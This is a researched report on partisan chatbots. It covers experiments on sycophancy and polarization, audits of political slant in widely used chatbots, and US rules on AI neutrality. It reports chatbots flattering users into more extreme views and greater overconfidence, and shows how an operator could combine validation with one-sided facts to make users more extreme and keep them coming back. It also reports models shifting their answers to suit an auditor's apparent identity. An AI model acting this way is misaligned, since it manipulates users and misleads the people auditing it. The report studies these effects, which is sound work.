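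A rise of 1.8 points is small, about 0.06 standard deviations, and it may not mean that people became more hostile, because the estimate covers only the gap, which also widens when people grow fonder of their own party. Everyone in the trial talked politics with a chatbot, so without a comparison group the trial can't show whether the chatbot caused the rise. Writing about an important issue and then thinking about both parties may be enough to widen the gap by 2 points. In that case, the agreeing ally had no effect and the other three chatbots calmed people more than the table shows.

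Still, these partisan chatbots were very gentle. Kim and colleagues had told all four to stay civil, an instruction that an operator who wanted to inflame users would remove first. The chatbots were so polite that only 54% of the people with a disagreeing ally said it had mostly disagreed with them.

At least four weeks later, 82% of the participants answered the questions again, and the differences in affective polarization had become too small to distinguish from chance. But people who had talked to a disagreeing ally still saw their own views as further from their party's. The conversations had no detectable effect on support for political violence, even at first, but hardly anyone supported it to begin with.

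Kim and colleagues note that 2 points on this measure equal about three years of rising animosity in the United States, and Lira Luttges and colleagues equate their 4.3 points with eight years. These comparisons help show how large the effects are but can mislead about their importance, because the national trend built up over decades and these effects were mostly gone within weeks. Neither team repeated the conversations, so the effect of daily use is as uncertain as it is for persuasion.

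People were also more satisfied with the agreeing ally than with any of the others and more willing to have similar discussions again, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to sell a calming chatbot.

### What agreement does to opinions

Experiments on sycophancy help explain that preference. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with a version of GPT-4o instructed to validate their views, one instructed to question them, or one given no instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare as topics, according to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026).

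*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a sycophantic chatbot made people's positions 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. A chatbot that questioned people made their positions 2.28 points less extreme than the control group's. GPT-4o without instructions didn't make people significantly more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to. These results suggest that the agreement that hardened people's opinions came more from the prompt than from the model's ordinary behaviour.

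The third experiment tested which part of the sycophancy affected users. Some chatbots supplied facts along with their agreement or disagreement, and others only validated users or disagreed with them. One-sided facts made people more extreme, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. An operator could therefore combine the two to make users more extreme and keep them coming back.

Participants also consistently preferred the sycophantic chatbots and considered them unbiased, while they considered the disagreeable ones highly biased. This weakens the argument that companies will keep their chatbots accurate because customers want accuracy, since customers may mistake agreement for accuracy and pay for a chatbot that agrees with them.

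Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show how one-sided facts can mislead even a careful reasoner. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, someone who sees a new example should adjust their confidence like this:

confidence after ∝ confidence before × probability of the example if the belief is true

People can draw sensible conclusions from examples only if they know how the examples were chosen. A sycophantic chatbot picks examples that fit what the user has just said, but the user counts them as independent evidence.

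Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that 80% or 20% of the other party's supporters despise people like them. The user mentions the 80% figure, and the chatbot describes three real supporters who do. If the user treats these as random picks, their confidence in the 80% figure rises from 50% to 80% after the first example, 94% after the second and over 98% after the third. Even if all three examples are true, they don't help the user tell which figure is right, because the chatbot could have found three such people in either case.

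Batista and Griffiths tested the idea by asking 557 people to guess the rule behind number sequences such as 2, 4, 6. GPT-5.1 with no special instructions about which sequences to show raised people's confidence about as much as openly sycophantic versions did. Only 5.9% of its users found the rule, compared with 29.5% of people who saw random sequences that fit the rule. Ordinary chatbots may therefore encourage overconfidence more than Rathje's result for GPT-4o suggests, though people feel less strongly about number puzzles than about gun control.

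Rathje's reported results don't cover hostility, and the closest evidence is about private quarrels. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, even one conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. Iyer, describing an earlier version of the paper, adds that the sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view.

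A partisan chatbot could leave out the other party's point of view in the same way. But a user who quarrels with a sister can apologize to her, which isn't possible with a party of several million strangers. The political effect could be weaker because users have less at stake, or stronger because they will never hear the other side's account.

One small study, however, suggests that a chatbot that agrees with its users may calm them. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people prepared for an online discussion with a chatbot that supported their views, opposed them or stayed balanced. Those with the supportive chatbot used more agreeable language when they later talked to a human partner. They may have felt surer of themselves and so had less need to be rude, or they may have copied the chatbot's manners. If they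 were copying it, an insulting chatbot could make its users ruder.

### A chatbot told to make people angry

None of these experiments included a chatbot instructed to make people angry at a political party. Such an experiment would most directly test whether an operator could inflame users on purpose, but there are good reasons to be cautious about running one.

Researchers who test an inflammatory chatbot would be trying to make volunteers despise their political opponents. University ethics boards weigh this harm against what researchers might learn, and telling volunteers the truth afterwards may not undo it. Volunteers could also take their anger out on people who never agreed to take part. The harm would be hardest to justify in the weeks before an election, which is also when the results would be most useful.

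Researchers would also face practical difficulties. A company whose model they use might refuse the job, as OpenAI refused El and Zou's fine-tuning on election statements. Some participants would probably quit when the chatbot started ranting. If the calmer ones quit, those who stayed would look angrier than the original group even if the chatbot had no effect, so the researchers would have to follow up everyone they had assigned, including those who quit.

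A milder trial seems feasible. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in *Science* in which changing the rank of hostile partisan posts in social media feeds altered people's affective polarization, so researchers can vary how much hostility people see. They could compare Kim's agreeing ally with a version that blames the other party for whatever problem the user raises. A third group would talk about cats and dogs, which would also show whether the agreeing ally widens the gap at all. Afterwards, everyone could talk to an agreeing opponent, the role that narrowed the gap most.

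Such a trial wouldn't have to be huge. Kim and colleagues had about 500 people in each group and could distinguish differences of roughly 2 points from chance. The new trial should report warmth towards each party separately, because only a fall in warmth towards the other party would show that the chatbot had inflamed anyone. It should also contact people again after a week and a month.

So far, the calming results come from chatbots with their current default behaviour, or in roles that researchers chose for them. Both are easy to change. The same model played all four parts in Kim's trial, so an operator could turn the agreeing opponent into an agreeing ally by editing a few sentences of its instructions, and users would probably enjoy the conversation more.

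## Audits of the political slant of widely used chatbots

The large AI companies say they want general assistants such as ChatGPT to treat both sides fairly, but most audits have found that these assistants lean left. The audits' results differ on how far the assistants lean and, for Grok, in which direction, partly because each method measures something different.

### Political quizzes

Quizzes such as the Political Compass are the easiest audits to run, and chatbots usually score on the left. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models scored between −1.23 and −0.42 on the Political Compass, on a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right). All six also scored on the left in Pew's quiz.

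The models' answers depended on who seemed to be asking. When the researchers presented the asker as a conservative Republican, the answers moved right, and this shift was eight times as large as the leftward one. The rightward shift was larger in models that started further left. The researchers conclude that a model partly adapts its answers to the auditor's apparent identity, so a quiz measures some sycophancy along with any settled lean.

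The same pattern could also arise because a model that already scores −1.2 has much more room to move right than left. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by repeating the test on a model fine-tuned to lean right. If lack of room is the cause, that model should shift mostly to the left.

*Framing the Narrative* (2026) reviews evidence that language models tend to answer yes and that their political scores vary with question format. If most statements in a quiz express left-wing views, a model that agrees with nearly everything will score as left-wing. *Large Means Left* (2025) used the Wahl-O-Mat, a German website that matches voters with parties, and found that neutral answers also skewed the results, bringing models closer to particular parties instead of placing them in the centre.

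Jan Zilinsky of the Technical University of Munich raises a more basic objection in *Measuring Partisan Bias and Issue Ownership in AI Models* (2026). He argues that a chatbot has neither opinions nor a vote, so researchers should study what it writes when users ask for help. Few users ask a chatbot whether it likes museums, as some questionnaires do. Quizzes still have some value, since Rozado's fine-tuned models leaned the same way in quizzes and in written policy advice. But a chatbot that picks "agree" when a quiz forces it to choose might give a balanced answer to the same question in ordinary use.

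### Ratings by ordinary people

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then asked Americans to judge pairs of answers without naming the models. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 ratings from 10,007 people, or about 18 per person.

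*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left lean in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. The Democrats' ratings are stronger evidence of a slant, because Democrats have little reason to imagine a bias in their own favour. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. On average, people's ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were indistinguishable from neutral.

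One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that abolishing it "promotes fairness", without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and people saw the answer as left-leaning. A Google model told to be neutral gave strong arguments for both sides.

People of every party gave unslanted answers their highest ratings, and telling the chatbots to be neutral reduced the slant people perceived, especially among Republicans. Answers written with that instruction used more words such as "balance" and "complex", so people may partly have been rewarding a careful tone. A chatbot could write in that tone and still leave out one side's best argument, and readers who had never heard the argument wouldn't notice the omission.

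Ratings also depend on what readers believe. If most people are wrong about crime rates, an accurate answer may look slanted to them. Hall accepts this weakness and told Harrison that neutrality is "not a panacea".

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a larger study, measured approval instead of slant by comparing how often liberals and conservatives approved of each model's answers. Researchers took 200 prompts from Reddit users, collected 1,600 answers from leading models and gathered 208,152 evaluations from 7,434 people. Every model except Grok got more approval from liberals.

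Someone may recognize that an answer favours their side and still approve of it, so measures of approval and perceived slant can give different results. The two studies nevertheless agree about most models, which makes it harder to attribute the left lean to a badly worded survey question.

### Counting each side's arguments

In June 2026, Washington Post reporter Schaul put questions from Westwood's study to six models. Schaul alone, rather than the study's thousands of raters, marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the model versions and the share of one-sided answers.

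| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

GPT-5.5 gave only one answer with exclusively right-leaning arguments. It favoured abolishing the electoral college and taxing the wealthy more. Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers and was the only model to offer an argument for using the military to conquer territory.

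The Post limited answers to 30 words, which probably made every model look more one-sided than it would in a normal conversation. Anthropic objected that its model normally has more space for context. But Gemini usually fitted both sides into the same 30 words, so the limit can't explain the differences between models. OpenAI said it could not reproduce the results.

Schaul also asked each question five times to check whether the answers were stable. He had an AI model sort the answers, and its sorting matched his 98% of the time. Careless scoring is therefore unlikely to explain the results, though "left" and "right" may still have been the wrong categories.

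DeepSeek looked neutral to Westwood's raters but strongly left-leaning to the Post a year later. The company had released newer models in between, and Westwood's team had allowed longer answers than the Post did, so either difference could explain the results.

Arya's result is the strangest because Arya had been the most conservative of the seven chatbots in the Brookings quizzes. The Post queried each model through its API, the connection that lets other software use a model directly, and supplied its own system prompt. WIRED's reporting suggested that much of Arya's conservatism came from Gab's instructions, which the Post's test may have bypassed. If so, the Post's result describes the underlying model better than the product Gab offers its users.

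### Making a model pick a candidate

In October 2026, the research group Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor, instructing them to name one candidate and not to hedge. Both models could search the web, and each answered three times per race, for a total of 1,437 answers per model. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) analyzed the published data.

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
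|---|---|---|
| Picked a Democrat or Republican | 1,111 | 1,038 |
| Of these, share for the favoured party | 97.4% Democratic | 91.7% Republican |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |

The percentages that made headlines leave out refusals and picks from outside the two main parties. Across all answers, GPT chose a Democrat 75% of the time and Grok chose a Republican 66% of the time. These figures are lower but still very lopsided.

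A forced choice can also make a small lean look huge. Suppose a model's reasoning favours the Democrat 51 to 49 in every race. If it has to name one person, it will name the Democrat every time and score 100%, the same as a model that favours the Democrat 90 to 10. The test is therefore a poor measure of a lean's size, though it is good at finding the direction.

Hardly anyone using the ordinary products would have received these answers, since the ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the same question when Convovo tested them. The API results changed when the researchers turned off search and listed the candidates with their parties. Grok then refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. Because Convovo made both changes at once, it's unclear whether Grok's Republican picks depended on what it found online or on the question's lack of party labels.

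Zilinsky used a gentler version of the test on 12 models. He described a voter and asked whether that voter should choose a Democrat or a Republican, varying the order of the parties. The models gave suitable advice to consistent liberals and consistent conservatives. Voters who said they disagreed with both parties or felt "politically homeless" were more revealing cases, because the prompt favoured neither side.

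The models recommended Democrats to these voters in 27.9% of answers and Republicans in 15.1%. Six of the 12 models had a significant Democratic lean, while those from xAI and DeepSeek tended to recommend Republicans. DeepSeek's results have varied across tests, with near-neutral ratings in one, a strong left lean in the Post's, and a Republican lean here.

### Looking at the sources

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested where chatbots get their facts about local politics. It used 12 partisan websites that look like independent local newspapers, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. Its analysts asked seven chatbots questions about candidates and issues the sites had covered.

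The chatbots cited at least one of the sites in 48.2% of 168 answers, according to Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026). The rate ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. The seven chatbots gave an average of 24 answers each, so those rates correspond to 7 and 17 answers. Only one of the 168 answers mentioned that a cited site was partisan.

NewsGuard chose questions that the sites had written about, so the rate for election questions in general is probably much lower. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini (Novaknown, *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites*, 2026). That is a reason for someone else to repeat the audit, although the answers and citations are easy enough to check.

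Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard's analysts suggest this is because the left-leaning sites publish far more often. If so, a search tool with no political lean would still cite them more, and a group could slant its answers by publishing in bulk.

A month later, NPR investigated a network of fake local news sites. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers about competitive House races, roughly half of those NPR collected, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). When asked which candidates in one Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, a site whose 16 stories were all about McCann.

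*Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that Google's products avoided promoting these sites. A company can therefore keep at least some of this material out of its answers.

Some audits combine accuracy, sourcing and slant in one score. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and found that 90% of their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or sourcing, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). A wrong polling date and a one-sided summary both count towards that figure, so it doesn't measure slant alone. Biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right.

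### Inside users' own accounts

An API test sends each question to a model without a real user's name, location or months of earlier conversations. The Princeton researchers therefore had their 160 participants install a browser extension that sent election questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts.

The Center for Information Technology Policy reports that with memory on, chatbots' answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. If the shift is equal on both sides, a Democrat and a Republican asking the same question would get answers about 0.2 standard deviations apart. That is less than 0.2 points on the judges' 6-point range, and few people comparing the two answers would notice the difference.

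Only 2 of the 576 answers in the Princeton audit outright recommended how to vote. Convovo's results were nearly the opposite, although both audits tested OpenAI's technology within two weeks of each other. The Princeton participants asked ordinary questions, such as whom to choose if they cared most about the cost of living, and ChatGPT did not have to pick anyone.

The shift seemed to come from what the answers emphasized. The researchers found no substantial difference in sources or tone. The finding on tone is the closest any of these audits comes to addressing whether chatbots inflame partisans, and it doesn't suggest that ChatGPT used its memory to make them angrier.

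The true effect of personalization may be somewhat larger than 0.10. Even with memory off, a model often has access to a user's full name and general location, so the answers used for comparison may already have been slightly personalized. The results also cover only ChatGPT users who were willing to install the extension.

An earlier study, *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gives an idea of how ChatGPT forms memories of a user's political views. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) set up accounts for an invented Democrat and an invented Republican. Repeating statements such as "I support DEI programs" up to ten times left nothing in memory. But after a discussion of abortion in which the "Democrat" gave reasons and answered questions, ChatGPT saved a detailed summary of that user's views.

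The two accounts then got different answers to questions on other subjects. Answers to the Republican mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, while answers to the Democrat mentioned "democracy" and "global" more often. The answers a blank account received were most like those given to a Democrat who had entered their views in the settings. The study used only a few accounts and eight questions, so it can show that such differences occur, but the Princeton audit is a much better guide to their size.

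### Companies that test their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish tests of political bias, but they describe the goal differently. Metaxa and Engler quote OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction", which the company pursues mainly through objectivity. Anthropic says it aims for "political even-handedness". An objective chatbot might explain the dispute over the electoral college without taking a side, while an even-handed one might write a one-sided essay on request if it would write an equally good one for the other side.

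OpenAI and Anthropic use similar methods. Each runs its own set of political prompts through its models and has an AI model score the answers, as Hall explains in *AI's Political Architecture*. OpenAI's test separates five kinds of bias. Anthropic has released its code so that others can run its test. Its technical report for Claude Opus 4.5 includes results for even-handedness, offering opposing perspectives and refusals.

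Several measures are better than one in an audit because a chatbot can do well on one by doing badly on another. A chatbot that refused every political request would treat both parties identically but be useless to both. One that added "others disagree" to every answer would mention opposing views without explaining them.

Both companies' tests also include prompts in which the user takes a side, which makes them more realistic than a list of neutral questions. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, people approved of answers to charged prompts significantly less often than answers to neutral prompts on the same issues, so a test without charged prompts would miss the cases that models handle worst.

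Hall mainly objects that the companies use their own models as judges. A model that learned a slant in training may not detect it in an answer, because the slant matches the model's own default phrasing. His team also found that AI scores often differed from Americans' ratings of the same text. He adds that even if the scores were right, the public would have little reason to trust a company that grades its own models.

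Independent evidence suggests that models are poor at judging slant. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models classifying news articles often labelled neutral ones as left-leaning, and correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content and only 2.0% of far-right content. A model that mistakes neutral text for left-leaning text would exaggerate a chatbot's left lean, so when a company uses its own model to grade its chatbot, the errors won't necessarily flatter the company.

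Still, recruiting 10,000 people for every update would be too expensive. AI judges are quick and cheap, and there are ways to make them more trustworthy. The Princeton team used judges from two different companies, and the Post compared its AI scorer's results with a reporter's. Companies could do the same and publish how often their judge agreed with a panel of Democrats and Republicans.

A bias score also needs a sensible comparison. According to The New Republic, when Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models leaned left and that Llama 4's lean was "comparable to Grok". Westwood's raters saw the models from Grok's maker as the second most left-leaning of all, but anyone who assumed that Grok was conservative would have taken Meta's comparison to mean that Llama had moved a long way right.

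### Grok on both sides of the scale

No other chatbot has produced such contradictory results.

| Audit | Result for Grok or its maker, xAI |
|---|---|
| Ratings by Americans, 2025 (Harrison) | Second strongest left lean of eight companies |
| Later run of the same study (*AI’s Political Architecture*) | Strongest left lean of the major models |
| Advice to voters who reject both parties (Zilinsky) | Tended to recommend Republicans |
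| Approval by liberals and conservatives (*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*) | The only model without a liberal lean |
| Washington Post, June 2026 (Schaul) | Gave only left-leaning arguments more often than only right-leaning ones |
| Forced voting advice, October 2026 (林) | Republican in 91.7% of two-party picks |

Political quizzes give conflicting results for Grok. Brookings found that it moved right on one quiz but was among "establishment liberals" on another. In a *Financial Times* simulation, Grok pushed most users to the right.

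The audits disagree partly because they tested different versions of the chatbots. xAI changed Grok's instructions several times in the summer of 2025 alone, and the Post tested version 4.3 while Convovo tested 4.7. Chatbots tested through an API may also lack the instructions given to the public version, or have others that researchers can't see. Convovo wrote no system prompt, yet each request to Grok contained about 1,240 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) that the team could neither read nor remove.

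Differences between versions can't be the whole explanation, because Convovo tested Grok 4.7 twice and got mostly Republican picks the first time and mostly refusals the second. The questions also matter. Grok could favour higher taxes when asked about taxes and still name the Republican when told to pick a candidate, especially if its search turns up material that favours Republicans.

An average score can hide differences between topics. On trans rights, Grok gave the Post only right-leaning arguments, which matched Musk's public position, while on many other subjects it leaned left. The Decoder takes this as a sign that someone at xAI deliberately adjusted its answers on particular topics. That is plausible, though one topic is weak evidence. If it's true, a user would learn very little from an overall score near the centre. Aldahoul and colleagues make the related point about the whole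 field that political scientists define ideology by the pattern of someone's positions, not by their distance from a neutral point.

Auditors could learn much more by running several methods on the same version of a chatbot in the same week, and they would need to keep repeating the tests. For its AI Watchman project, Danaé Metaxa's team asks models about hundreds of topics every week. In September 2025, while Texas lawmakers debated a bill on abortion pills, GPT-5 seemed to refuse more prompts about abortion, then returned to normal a week later. Metaxa and Engler caution that this doesn't prove OpenAI changed anything because of the bill, but a yearly audit would almost certainly have missed such a brief increase.

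### Where the default lean comes from

Left-leaning training text can explain only part of the lean. A model that has had only this first round of training, known as a base model, simply continues the text it is given. Companies then train it to follow instructions and behave well, partly by paying people to score its answers. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes research in which models that had gone through this second stage leaned further left than their base models, so something in the later training seems to add to the lean.

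Nobody has shown exactly what causes the slant. The people who score answers may have political preferences, or the companies' idea of good behaviour may be closer to one side. For example, a model that has learned to avoid offending minorities may carry that caution into questions about immigration or policing. This would resemble how the effects of partisan training on economics spread to other subjects in Graham and colleagues' experiment.

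*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) goes further and argues that training a model to behave well inevitably makes it lean left. Gemini's answers are hard to reconcile with the strongest form of this claim, because Google presumably trains its models to behave well too, yet Gemini gave both sides in nearly every answer. Westwood's team also reduced the perceived slant with a simple instruction. The models may still have a left-leaning inclination that doesn't show in their answers, which are all that users see.

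*Large Means Left* found that larger models leaned further left in the German voting test, and that the lean changed with the language of the statements. Where a company was based made no significant difference, which is consistent with developers around the world training on much of the same text. Grok's left-leaning answers may have the same cause, or may come from training on other chatbots' output, as The Decoder suggests.

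Companies can also change the lean on purpose. Metaxa and Engler cite research in which showing models diverse viewpoints during later training led them to summarize several positions instead of taking one. The default lean can make a partisan chatbot easier or harder to build, depending on which side it is meant to favour. Truth Search's left-of-centre quiz answers show how much of that lean can persist even when a chatbot uses a conservative selection of sources.

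### Whether accuracy and neutrality conflict

If one party's supporters believe more false things about a subject, an accurate chatbot will contradict them more often and look biased. Metaxa and Engler argue that this is a real problem, citing research in which training models to be truthful produced a left-leaning bias. They warn that making models "unbiased" could make them less truthful. They also think misinformation is more widespread on the American right, so equal treatment might not serve the public. The Decoder makes a similar objection to the Post's test because some right-leaning positions on the test's topics conflict with scientific consensus.

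This argument is strong for questions of fact. A chatbot shouldn't take a middle position on whether Trump won the 2020 election. Hall, who favours neutrality on contested issues, writes in *AI's Political Architecture* that Google had to fix Gemini after it declined, in February 2024, to say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done more harm to society.

But accuracy can't explain most of the lean that Westwood's raters saw, because Hall and his colleagues chose topics with no clearly correct answer. Facts about murder rates can't establish whether the state should execute murderers, so a model that takes either side is making a value judgment. GPT-5.5 also made a value judgment when it endorsed abolishing the electoral college.

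Balanced answers, which describe both sides and recommend nothing, tend to favour the status quo, as Hall concedes to Harrison. Ceren Budak, who studies technology and polarization at the University of Michigan, told Schaul that "neutrality is only one of the values" people care about, and that she worries more about answers that harm vulnerable groups. Gemini's argument for conquering territory is a good test of how far someone wants balance to go.

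An audit could avoid some of this dispute by scoring the two kinds of question separately. It would score answers to "Does the death penalty deter murder?" for accuracy, including honesty about weak evidence, and answers to "Should we keep it?" for balance. A chatbot could then do well on both, and a company couldn't excuse one-sided opinions by pointing to the chatbot's accuracy. Someone would still have to decide which questions the evidence has settled. Hall calls that enormously difficult, and partisans will often disagree about it.

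## Rules and company commitments that bear on partisan chatbots

The US Constitution largely keeps the government from deciding what counts as a neutral answer from a private company's chatbot. The government has more say over the chatbots it buys, and the European Union bans some kinds of manipulation. Lawmakers did not write any of these rules with inflammatory chatbots in mind, so the rules cover openly partisan products, covertly slanted ones and retrained open models very unevenly.

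### How far the First Amendment protects slant

The First Amendment restrains governments, not companies. The closest precedent for chatbots is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), which concerned social media laws in Florida and Texas. The Texas law barred large platforms from removing, demoting or labelling posts because of their viewpoint. The majority reasoned that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". Justice Elena Kagan wrote, in a passage quoted in AEI's *The Supreme Court's Rebuke of Government Manipulation of the Marketplace of Ideas*, that it isn't the government's job to "un-bias" private expression.

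The majority relied partly on an older case, in which the Court ruled that a Florida law interfered with editors' choices by making newspapers give political candidates space to reply to criticism. A law that made Gab's Arya add the Democratic case to every conservative answer would look much the same. The Fairness Doctrine imposed a similar requirement, but only on licensed broadcast stations.

*Moody* doesn't settle the matter for chatbots. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered. Its reasoning was about feeds of posts that people had written, whereas a chatbot writes new text that no employee has read.

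Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that the First Amendment protects chatbot output because companies exercise editorial control when they choose training data, aims and guardrails, and because Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source. The editorial control argument works best for deliberate slant. Gab chose Arya's politics much as an editor would, whereas nobody may have chosen the leftward lean of a mainstream chatbot. The right to receive ideas would cover both deliberate and unintended slant.

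Courts have yet to decide whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output. In May 2025, in a suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies, Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared" to treat chatbot output as speech "at this stage". According to MTSU, she also found that users have a right to receive it. Lyons (2026) notes in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the case settled without a definitive answer.

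AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* predicts that courts would strike down a law imposing viewpoint neutrality on chatbots. They would probably apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that a law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. A law against covert slant might also be hard to defend. When the Supreme Court upheld the law against TikTok, it relied on the risk to users' data and didn't endorse the government's concern about "covert content manipulation" by China.

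A law about how a product holds attention might fare better in court than one about its viewpoint. In August 2026, a federal court in San Jose refused to block a California law that restricts children's access to personalized feeds. In *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, Masnick (2026) strongly criticizes the ruling, which he says leaves recommendations unprotected. A legislature could try to apply the same reasoning to chatbots trained to prolong conversations, whatever their politics. But regulating what a chatbot writes for adults would go much further than limiting children's feeds.

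People harmed by a user the chatbot inflamed could also sue its operator. Tone (2026), who writes for the free-speech group FIRE, argues in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* that most such claims should fail if the harm comes from words. Tone cites the case of two mushroom hunters who needed liver transplants after trusting an encyclopedia's mistake. An appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable, partly because the threat of lawsuits would discourage people from sharing ideas. By that reasoning, an operator would rarely be liable for making users despise the other party. Courts have been more willing to impose liability for detailed help with a specific crime.

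### The federal order on "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It covers only the language models that federal agencies buy, and it advises the government to be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. Trump went further in his remarks, urging all American companies to join in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

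Under the order, agencies may buy only models that meet two principles. Truth-seeking requires models to give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality requires them to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing the system prompt or similar documents.

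This wording restricts hidden slant more than open slant. A conservative chatbot with a published prompt might satisfy the rule for developers, though it could hardly be called a nonpartisan tool. An unintended leftward lean wouldn't break the developer rule.

That December, the White House budget office, headed by Russell Vought, told agencies how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". New contracts must include both principles, and agencies can ask vendors for system prompts and the results of bias tests. The instructions expire after two years unless the office extends them. They are optional for models that agencies obtain under a free open-source licence, although Vought tells agencies to check these models before using them.

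The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains a stricter contract clause, which says a model's answers must not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint unless a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective. Arya would not meet this standard, no matter how openly Gab advertised its politics. Contractors must test for bias and correct any serious bias at their own expense. If they don't, the department can withhold payment or end the contract.

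Contractors must also give advance notice of changes likely to affect neutrality. The clause lists changes to the model's architecture, training data, safety policies and moderation settings. It doesn't name system prompts, which the department has to ask to see, so a contractor could argue that it didn't have to announce prompt edits like those xAI made to Grok in July 2025.

The General Services Administration, which buys for many agencies, has drafted its own clause. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the March 2026 draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a model was unbiased, while the June draft requires them to ensure it. The privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organizations want the agency to remove the requirement. They argue that terms such as "objectivity" are undefined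 and that officials could test models with their own benchmarks, so an administration could pressure developers to make models that suit its politics.

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, argues that enforcement is too weak because vendors largely evaluate themselves and agencies have to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". xAI signed an 18-month contract in September 2025 to supply Grok for $0.42 per agency. A coalition that included Hickok's organization warned the budget office that Grok was neither objective nor neutral. In March 2026 the government was still using Grok widely, including on a Defense Department platform that serves more than 3 million people.

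Even strict enforcement would not restrict public chatbots. xAI already sold businesses a version of Grok without the political instructions, and it could sell the government a similar version while slanting the public one as it liked.

### Vance, Musk and whose slant counts

In a speech in Alabama on December 1, 2026, after heavy Republican losses in the midterms, Vice President JD Vance claimed that the creators of nearly every powerful AI model are extremely secular and progressive, "with the possible exception of Elon Musk" (Webindia123, *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views*, 2026). He said that without accountability they would "embed their worldview" in every answer. Molloy (2026) replied in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well* that Musk is "the one guy who's been caught doing it".

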